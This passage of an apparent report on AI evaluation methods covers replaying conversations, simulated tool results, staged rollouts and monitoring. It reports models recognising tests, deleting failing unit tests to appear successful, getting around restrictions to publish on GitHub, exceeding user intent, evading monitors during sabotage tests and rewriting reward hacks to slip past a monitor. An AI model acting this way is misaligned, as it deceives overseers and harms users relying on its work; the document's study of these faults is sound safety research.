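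This is fairly good news for OpenAI, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since corrected it. If changed conversations had caused most of the error, OpenAI would instead have needed fresher data or a forecast of how usage would change.

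Fresher data would help somewhat anyway. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The researchers had sampled from a long period, and now think the most recent weeks may be the better choice.

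A developer can also check the environment before release by replaying conversations with the old model, whose real rates it already knows. It could then scale the new model's forecast by the old model's error, but this works only if the environment distorts both models' rates by the same proportion. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 up by the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the same correction would lower the GPT-5.4 forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the real rate of 11.4.

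### Finding faults that nobody listed

The audit in the third step looks for new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. The new model produced the fault itself, so the old conversations did not need to contain it. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case and the fault was fairly common.

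For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. They audited about 700,000 real conversations and found none. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in that many conversations, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown faults, which raises the total chance of missing one to 5%. They also assumed that the audit detects every fault that occurs at least ten times, but one past success isn't enough to show that it does.

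OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives more direct evidence about unknown faults. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate an unforeseen fault, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them high enough to be sent to a human reviewer. OpenAI is therefore adding stages that flag unusual cases with lower ratings for people.

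### Whether models recognise the simulation

OpenAI notes that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Replay should reduce this problem because its prompts come from real conversations. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Simulated replies | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
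| A separate copy of the model labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests) |
| The model reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests, some public and some private, included coding tasks and mathematics questions. Their format often made them recognisable as tests, for example when a task looked like an exam or asked for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with homework.

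These results strongly favour replay over traditional tests, but this was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a real release, a candidate has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a more capable candidate might notice that the style isn't its own. The first row also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked.

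### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Chat is easier to replay than the work of agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, servers and earlier actions. It is often impossible to reconstruct all of these exactly. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead would risk the harm the simulation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Without further help, the invented results were easy to recognise. The researchers improved them by giving the simulating model four resources:

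- the original session, so that a repeated command returns the same result, including any temporary failure
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands that need no network
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A GPT-5.4 model then had to tell a real ending of each session from a simulated one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the extra resources and in 49.5% with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI reports a similar result in the GPT-5.5 system card, where the judge picked the original 52.5% of the time.

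This is a large improvement, though it only shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the difference. The simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4 models and may have missed the same clues, even though the researchers had adjusted the instructions of both over eight rounds. The sessions also came only from traffic for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The more important check is whether misbehaviour is as common in simulated sessions as in real ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, OpenAI found that the rates matched the real ones, but only just within the margin of error.

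The original session is least useful when the candidate model acts very differently from the old assistant. If the old assistant fixed a bug in one file and the candidate model rebuilds the whole project, the simulator has few real results to copy. A model's most novel behaviour may therefore be the hardest to simulate.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public dataset WildChat could replace them. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 by people who used ChatGPT for free and agreed to share the text. They regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5-series models. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions also correctly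 identified which of two models would show a fault less often in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

The results depend heavily on the type of fault. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. For six categories involving tools and longer tasks, such as misreporting tool results, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little of this kind of work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. The maker of the coding assistant would learn very little from WildChat about deleted unit tests.

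An outside evaluator usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which matters for faults that depend on intent. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that invents high-risk scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings agree because ordinary conversations reveal something about behaviour in dangerous situations, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as giving in too easily to a user. Their judge was an OpenAI model and might favour OpenAI's models. A second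 judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Faults too rare to appear in a sample

Replay can only find a fault that occurs in the sampled conversations. If a fault has probability p in each conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

In OpenAI's example, a failure occurs once in ten million conversations and the sample contains one million. Here np = 0.1, so the chance that the sample contains at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. But if users then had 100 million conversations with the model, about ten would contain the failure.

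A sample has a 95% chance of containing a fault at least once if the expected number of cases is about 3, because the chance of seeing none is then e^(−3), or about 0.05. A sample of 100,000 is therefore enough to detect faults that occur about 0.003% of the time, and detecting the one-in-ten-million failure would take a sample of 30 million. Measuring a rate takes more data than noticing a fault. With 3 observed cases, the standard error is more than half of the estimate, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 cases. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

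Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards. Suppose one in ten million conversations produces a failure, 1% of conversations involve deleting files, and 90% of failures happen in that 1%. The failure rate within this group is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 9 × 10⁻⁶. A million conversations from the group would contain about nine failures, so the developer would almost certainly see at least one. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 would then give an estimate of the group's contribution to the overall failure rate. This sample would still miss the 10% of failures that happen outside the group. The developer also has to know which conversations are risky, which is difficult for a fault it has not imagined.

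No sampling scheme can find a fault that depends on something absent from the old conversations. If the next version of the coding assistant can manage cloud servers for the first time, no old conversation will contain a request that leads it to delete a server. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend other methods for the rarest and most serious failures.

Grading errors also matter more when a fault is rare. If a fault occurs in 1 of 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags 10 of 100,000 sound ones, about ten of every eleven flags are false. Comparing the forecast with the rate after release will not reveal this, because both use the same grader. A forecast of 11 per 100,000 would match the measured rate, although the true rate is 1 per 100,000.

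### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Developers still need invented scenarios to test dangerous situations that ordinary users rarely create. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make such scenarios harder to recognise as invented in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They worked with Petri, in which an auditor model plays the user, writes the results of tool calls and leads the tested model through a scenario.

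Their first technique, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it. In the main version, the auditor drafts four possible moves. It revises each draft twice, each time after a separate copy of the tested model criticises the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use. The copy then compares the revised drafts in pairs, and the audit continues with the most realistic one.

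The second technique, DISH, applies to coding. It runs the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool descriptions are real. The auditor still invents the task and the results.

To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model chose the audit.

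| Tested model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | Coding audit with DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques help, but the models still recognise most audits. Only the DISH results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the best result for every model, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 49.5% for OpenAI's tool simulator, because the judge there compared only the endings of real sessions, while the judge here read a whole invented scenario.

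Extreme tasks explain only part of the gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that the tasks were ordinary. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique on its own reached a 20% win rate against the original sessions, so the way the auditor continues a session must still distinguish it from a real one.

Realism also changes what an audit finds. Ordinary audits often gave Sonnet 4.6 an openly harmful request, which it refused. In the more realistic audits, the harm built up slowly as part of routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it more often. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell, because the realistic audits lacked the dramatic situations in which it took drastic action without being asked, such as emailing a regulator. A developer that used only ordinary audits would have underestimated Sonnet 4.6's tendency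 to go along with harm and perhaps overestimated GPT-5.5's tendency to take drastic action.

Critique refinement also has drawbacks. The audits drift from what the evaluator wanted to test, especially with GPT-5.5, whose score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The tested model also helps design its own test, which could allow a scheming model to influence the result. The researchers saw no sign of this but did not investigate it. The technique also takes a lot of computation. When the researchers used a similar amount of computation on longer audits with more attempts, they found more worrying behaviour, but the audits were less realistic. Longer audits are better for finding as many faults as possible, and critique refinement is better if the developer suspects that the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

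Replay and invented scenarios can also be combined. Ahlqvist and colleagues mention LURE, a method that replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. For the coding assistant, testers could add a bug that is almost impossible to repair to a real session. This would show what the assistant does in a rare situation within a realistic setting, though it would not measure how often the behaviour occurs naturally.

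### Decisions that replay can inform

Deployment simulation needs a finished candidate model, so it mainly informs the release decision and late fixes. By then the developer has already paid for pretraining, but it can still delay the release, fine-tune the model again, change the system prompt, restrict permissions or prepare a monitor for a fault that is forecast to increase. OpenAI says it has used the results to find gaps in its traditional tests, choose safeguards and make deployment decisions.

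Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with the new model and estimated that 0.056% of its replies might break OpenAI's rules on harassment, before any other safeguards were applied. OpenAI cautions in the system card that some estimates made this way have significant biases. It also replayed internal coding sessions and found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the cases were minor. For both models, 0.01% of cases reached the second-highest severity level and none reached the highest.

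OpenAI grouped the flagged sessions by situation and action, and found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started work when the user had only asked a question. This detail is useful for a late fix because an engineer can write an instruction or a permission rule against each behaviour. A higher overall rate would not show what to change.

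An unfavourable comparison does not have to stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it found that the model tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The company has to decide what is acceptable, because a forecast does not set that limit.

Replay can also test safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI described replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had taken misaligned actions, this time with a new monitoring system in place. The new system caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be minor. Because OpenAI chose tasks that had already gone wrong, the results can be used to estimate how often the monitor catches such actions, but not how often they occur.

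OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass alignment evaluations before wide internal use, which moves the decision one stage earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as it did for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks are independent, a sample this size has a 95% chance of including a given fault that occurs on average once in 18,000 tasks.

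The fall in flags may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, they would flag fewer cases even if Astra's behaviour had not changed. OpenAI could estimate this effect by having the graders score both models again without the reasoning. If Astra's advantage shrank considerably, part of the measured improvement would probably be due to what Astra writes in its reasoning.

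The maker of the coding assistant should therefore consider the method's known errors when deciding how to respond to a forecast. Forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a predicted 20% rise in unit-test deletions is no reason to delay a release. A predicted tenfold rise is a good reason to read the flagged sessions, which takes an engineer a few hours and shows whether the fault is real. A predicted large fall needs the same check, because the method also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking.

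## Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

The maker of the coding assistant can use a staged rollout to find out what a new version does when customers ask for something new, which replaying old conversations can't show. The company applies a rule to the data from each step to decide whether to continue, hold at the current step or return every customer to the old version.

### What a small first step can reveal

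As with replayed conversations, the company has a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once if the expected number of cases is about three. If a fault occurs independently with probability r in each interaction, the company therefore needs about 3/r interactions for that chance of seeing it, or 300,000 if the fault occurs once in 100,000.

Now suppose the company has 100,000 customers who each send ten requests a day, and it moves to the next step every day.

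| Day | Customers with access | Requests so far | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of having appeared | Chance that a 1-in-100,000 fault has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 45% |
| 3 | 20% | 260,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 93% |
| 4 | 50% | 760,000 | 1 in 250,000 | Over 99.9% |

A first day without failures is therefore weak evidence. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of not appearing that day, and it would cause about 100 failures a day after full release. To find the 1-in-100,000 fault with 95% probability during the first step, the company would have to stay at 1% for 30 days.

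The monitor's chance of catching the fault depends on the traffic, although in the worked example we assumed it was the same at the end of each step. For the 1-in-100,000 fault, the chance is 10% on the first day and 39% on the second, even if the monitor recognises every failure. If it recognises only half of them, the company needs 6/r interactions instead of 3/r.

Requests from the same customer also resemble one another, so they are not fully independent. If one customer in 2,000 has an unusual setup that triggers the fault, a first rollout step with 1,000 customers has only a 39% chance of including one of them, however long the step lasts.

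### Rules from software engineering

Companies that run websites and mobile apps faced this problem before AI developers did. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from Uber. In the paper's example, a new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day per step. Until the last step, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. A program compares the two groups on measures such as successful logins and app crashes.

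The program checks every hour, which would cause trouble with an ordinary statistical test. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate for a single look at the data, and a week of hourly checks means 168 looks. The Uber method uses a sequential test, which keeps the total false-alarm rate below a chosen level α however often the program looks. It raises an alarm when zero lies outside the interval

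observed difference ± √[ (V(V + τ)/τ) · (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))) ],

where V is the variance of the observed difference and τ describes how large a real difference the engineers consider plausible. With α = 0.05 and V = τ, the interval extends 3.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with about 2 for a single look. The program therefore needs stronger evidence at any given moment, but it can act as soon as that evidence arrives.

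Zhao and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the sample size. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, each group needs 16.9(v₁ + v₂)/δ² observations, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances within the two groups and δ is the difference to be detected. If customers normally accept 70% of the assistant's changes and the new version lowers this to 66.5%, the company needs about 6,000 sessions per group to detect the drop. If the new version doubles the rate of a rare fault from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the company needs about 5 million sessions per group, which would take more than 500 days to collect at the 1% step.

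The test determines when to stop the rollout, and a second rule sets how fast it expands. The simplest rule is a fixed timetable. A power-based rule gives the next step as many users as the test needs to detect a difference of a chosen size. A risk-based rule expands the rollout as far as possible while keeping the probability of a loss larger than C below a limit R. Suppose the company accepts a 10% risk (R) of spoiling more than 100 sessions (C). It expects no change in the success rate, but its estimate has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The rule then allows 100/(1.28 × 0.01), or about 7,800 sessions. Once further data reduce the standard deviation to 0.2 points, the rule allows about 39,000.

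The researchers compared the rules on seven days of data from a real rollout, which they split at random 200 times. To imitate a faulty feature, they shifted the metric by about 5% in the group with the new version.

| Rule | Hours until full rollout of a sound feature | Hours until detection of a faulty one | Faulty rollouts that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable, slower | 67 | 58 | 12% |
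| Timetable, faster | 63 | 52 | 22% |
| Power-based | 60 | 54 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 52 | 44 | 12% |

Every rule detected at least 97% of the faulty features. The risk-based rule was clearly the fastest, but no safer than the slower timetable. On artificial data, the risk-based rule exceeded the loss limit 10% of the time, compared with 5% for that timetable. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a timetable because engineers can easily understand and control it.

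### What changes when the product is an agent

Unlike a faulty app feature, which usually makes the obvious measures worse, the coding assistant's fault improves one of them. Deleting a failing unit test raises the share of sessions that end with all tests passing, so the sequential test would show an improvement. To detect this, the company has to count deleted tests directly, which it will do only if it already suspects the fault.

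Some harms also take time to appear, and small steps limit the damage done before the company notices. If it noticed every failure at once and stopped, a 1-in-100,000 fault would do damage only once, whatever the size of the step. Suppose instead that a deleted unit test leads to a complaint only 14 days later, when the customer's software breaks. With the daily timetable above, the first failure would typically happen on the third day, and there would have been about 130 failures by the time of the complaint. If the company had stayed at 1%, there would have been two or three. A rule based only on sample size doesn't account for this delay, so a step should also last at least as long as the slowest harm the company wants to catch takes to appear.

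User behaviour also changes over time. Customers may read every edit in the first week but accept edits without looking two months later, and attackers need time to discover what they can trick the new version into doing. Data from an early step may therefore not predict later behaviour. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows for some change by treating a rollout as a series of decisions whose rewards vary over time, but it demonstrates the method on software reliability data, not AI agents.

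The last difference is in what rollback restores. When Uber switches a feature off for everyone, users get the old version back. Switching off the coding assistant stops further deletions but does not restore the tests it has already deleted. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that an agent's small early error can grow over many steps into a serious action, often while nobody is watching. An attack that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent do something irreversible.

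OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harmless leak that no rollback could have undone. During an internal test, a model that was supposed to post its results only on the company's Slack got around its restrictions and also published them on GitHub, as the public benchmark's instructions required. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another company.

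For such actions, it makes sense to extend both access and permissions in steps. OpenAI lets business customers restrict GPT-6 Astra to approved websites and applications and require a person's approval before consequential actions. A customer could first let the coding assistant propose edits, then let it make them in a copy of the project, and finally let it change the main version.

### A simulated hospital with many agents

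A customer that adopts one agent will often adopt more, and has to keep track of all of them. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) simulates this from the customer's side. The simulation covers the early months of use and takes the agents as given, so it doesn't include how a developer trains them, evaluates them or decides to release them.

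The simulation contains three invented organisations with 150, 400 and 800 beds, which start with 4, 10 and 22 agents and add an average of 1, 2 and 3.5 a month. Each operates under four conditions: no governance, a central register of agents, a light version of the general risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, or the researchers' own scheme, UALM. UALM adds automatic enforcement of rules, limits on access to patient data, and removal of an agent's credentials when it retires. The researchers simulated six months of each of the 12 combinations 1,000 times. Every month, the simulation randomly selects which agents suffer one of seven kinds of event. For example, an agent has a base probability of 8% of drifting outside its approved role and 4% of facing a prompt injection attempt.

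The closest comparison is between UALM and the light NIST framework. These are the results on all seven measures for the medium-sized organisation in the sixth month:

| Measure | Light NIST framework | UALM |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | 76.5% | 89.4% |
| Days to revoke credentials | 15.5 | 3.1 |
| Tool calls logged | 54.9% | 86.5% |
| Agents without an active owner or approval | 12.4% | 6.4% |
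| Workflows limited to necessary patient data | 40.5% | 71.7% |
| Agents outside their approved setup | 27.3% | 14.6% |
| Incidents per agent per month | 0.24 | 0.12 |

UALM also reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance.

These differences mostly follow from the researchers' assumptions. They assumed that a fully working UALM detects 78% to 92% of events, depending on the kind, and that the light NIST framework detects 25% to 50%. They also assumed that UALM's effectiveness rises from 50% in the first month to 97% in the sixth, averaging 78%. Multiplying UALM's detection rates by this average gives 61% to 72%, close to the 62% to 74% that the simulation produced. A growing number of agents would explain the small excess, since more events would then fall in the later months, when UALM is more effective.

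All 105 statistical comparisons gave p-values below 0.001, but this adds little because, with 1,000 runs per combination, almost any difference in the inputs becomes statistically significant. The tests also cannot show whether a real hospital would detect 80% of events or 30%. Prakash and colleagues state that their probabilities are assumptions and their results are projections.

The simulation is more useful for questions that its inputs don't answer so directly, such as what happens if adoption stalls. With effectiveness stuck at about 74%, the medium organisation had 0.186 incidents per agent per month, compared with 0.111 on the normal path. The paper says that stalling erases about 80% of the benefit, but its own figures suggest about 45%. A 60% reduction to 0.111 implies a rate of about 0.28 without governance, so the normal benefit is 0.167, of which stalling loses 0.075. Faster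 adoption lowered the rate only to 0.106.

A warning sign that works with a few agents may not work with many. Without governance, a higher share of ownerless agents in the medium organisation tended to be followed by more incidents a month later (a correlation of 0.60). In the large organisation the correlation was about −0.47, perhaps because incidents had levelled off while the number of ownerless agents kept rising. A company that sets an alarm threshold during a small first stage of a rollout should therefore recheck it at each larger stage.

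The monitoring system can also fail. Prakash and colleagues assumed a 0.5% monthly chance of an outage in UALM's central controls, and incidents rose about 2.8-fold during one. Only about 3% of six-month runs would include an outage, so the averages barely reflect this increase.

### How much human review a target requires

A staged rollout can also vary how much of the agent's work a person checks. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a September study from Scale AI, examines how little review is needed to reach a chosen reliability. READY covers the decision to deploy a finished agent on a particular task and treats the model as fixed.

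In their case study, an agent reads a patient's records, answers a question about past care and states how confident it is. Answers with confidence above a threshold are accepted automatically, and a clinician reviews the rest. If a share c of answers is accepted, a share a of those is right, and reviewers resolve a share h of the others correctly, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

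The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold, aiming for an R of 81%, five points above the real target of 76%. They then applied the same threshold to the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for R was at least 76%. Nobody reviewed the uncertain answers. The researchers assumed h was 0.9.

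| System | Right without review | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Does not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases. At $50 per review, that adds $4.80 per case, so Sonnet 5 is cheaper unless it costs at least that much more to run. The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the company chose cases for review at random, it would have to review almost half of either system's cases to reach 81% accuracy. Choosing them by confidence lowers the share reviewed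 by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 8 for GPT-5.4.

The last column matters because the 90% reviewer accuracy is an assumption, and the answers sent for review are probably harder than average. If reviewers got only 75% of them right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

However, ranking systems at a single target can mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence levels, so no usable threshold short of full review met the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a better confidence signal than MiniMax M3 and the same accuracy, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it.

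The maker of the coding assistant could use the same method to decide how many edits customers may accept without review at each step of the rollout. But an assistant that deletes a unit test and reports success may well state high confidence, and routing by confidence would then miss the fault that matters most. Review at the end of a task also comes too late to prevent actions the agent has already taken. Saved runs aren't enough to compare rules that let people intervene during the task, because each intervention changes what the agent does next.

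### Two staged releases at OpenAI

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw it get around restrictions in ways that the existing evaluations had not revealed. In one case, each action looked acceptable by itself but the sequence did not. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

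This is a fairly clear success for staged rollout, since a small group of users found faults that testing had missed and OpenAI reversed the step. But almost all the evidence stayed inside the company, which could read the model's actions and reasoning. The public learned of the failures only from the July account, after access had resumed. The account reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but does not give the number of sessions. If the monitor recognises every serious case, 3,000 clean sessions would rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000, and 300,000 would rule out rates above about 1 in 100,000. Limits on internal users also do not cover a model under evaluation, and the Hugging Face incident began during an evaluation.

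OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to outside users in September. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a slower rollout for the most advanced cybersecurity functions, which would go first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders.

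| Step | What it could reveal | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, limited internal use | Faults in very long tasks | OpenAI; the public later, in summary |
| Astra, selected organisations | Faults and false alarms in those organisations' work | OpenAI; each organisation for its own tasks |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions, small test group | Usefulness for defence, gaps in the safeguards | OpenAI and the testers |
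| Astra, paying users and developers | Rarer faults, unexpected uses, attempts at misuse | OpenAI; each user for their own tasks |

Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes Astra's first users as business customers of OpenAI's cybersecurity platform, so unlike Uber's first 1%, they were not a random sample. Their work could show whether the safeguards interrupt legitimate security research, but OpenAI can learn little from it about how a student or an accountant would use the model. The testers are also poor evidence about criminals, because OpenAI chose them for being trustworthy. The slow cyber track is mainly a way to keep a dangerous capability from most people, and would be worth having even if it produced no data.

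The first step was also short. A few days are enough to find common faults, but not harms that take weeks to appear. OpenAI was under commercial pressure not to make the step longer. Paying users complained about waiting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to them.

OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to make up for this. It monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, and the monitor can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then be asked to review the action, while a task run through the API stops without this review. OpenAI expected some false alarms, especially in long tasks. In its tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. If the monitor misses such cases in ordinary use, more traffic will not help OpenAI find them.

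OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before any public release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said in late September that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. When internal tests can reveal a fault, holding the model back at this stage delays the company's release but exposes no customers to the fault. OpenAI's accounts of these releases include no numerical rule for when to continue, hold or reverse a rollout, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model with the same results would also be held.

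## Checking simulators against real development pipelines

The simulators described so far run mostly on assumed rates, and outsiders can rarely compare those rates with what happens inside a company. But even a simulator that uses assumed rates can help a developer decide what to measure first.

### From a ranking to a measurement

In the worked example, better monitoring ranks first if the evaluation and the monitor fail independently. It loses first place once about 2% of faulty models are ones that neither can detect. An error in the base rate changes the expected harm of every option by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ranking. To choose an option, the company should therefore measure the shared blind spot before it refines its estimate of the base rate.

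Suppose the company plants faults in 160 copies of the coding assistant and puts each copy through the evaluation and two monitor checks on simulated traffic. If the checks are independent, 32 copies should pass the evaluation, and about 8 of those should also get past both monitor checks. If all three checks miss the same 15% of faults, about 26 copies should get through. With independent checks, more than 14 would rarely get through by chance, so a higher count would be evidence against the version of the simulator that assumes independence. If 26 copies get through, the company replaces the assumed overlap of zero with the measured one, and cleaning the training data then ranks above better monitoring.

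A blind spot of 2% would add only two or three survivors, which could easily happen by chance. The company could find one that small by running the monitor ten times on every copy that passes the evaluation, using a different session each time. If the monitor catches a detectable fault half the time, it will miss that fault ten times in a row in only about 1 in 1,000 cases, so almost any copy that survives all ten runs has a fault the monitor cannot detect. If none of the 160 copies survives, the company can be about 95% confident that the blind spot is below 2%, at least for the kinds of fault it planted.

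### Five quantities and who holds them

| Quantity | Public evidence | What mostly developers hold |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate by training method | Experiments on small models; scattered figures from large training runs | Saved checkpoints, training tasks and rewards, test results from during training |
| Detection rate of each check | Catch rates for faults that the testers already knew about | Monitor settings, share of activity monitored, flags that nobody reviewed |
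| Overlap between what different checks miss | A few single cases | Results of several checks on the same models or sessions |
| Number of rejected models | Occasional announcements that a company has held a model back | Records of abandoned runs and failed candidates |
| Time from fault to discovery | Timelines of a few serious incidents | Activity logs, incident reports and what staff noticed at the time |

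Charnock and colleagues collect many of the published figures, but few can be used directly in a simulator. For example, while OpenAI trained its o3 model for capabilities with reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being tested in its reasoning rose from 2% to over 20%. Those figures cover one model at different times, and estimating a base rate for each training method would require comparable runs with different methods.

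Detection rates depend on what the monitor can read and how well the behavior is disguised. METR found that access to an agent's reasoning raised the average detection rate from 52% to 80%. In Anthropic's tests, its training monitor reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, which are ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. When a model that could see the monitor's reasoning repeatedly rewrote the detected hacks, about 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this condition unrealistically hard.

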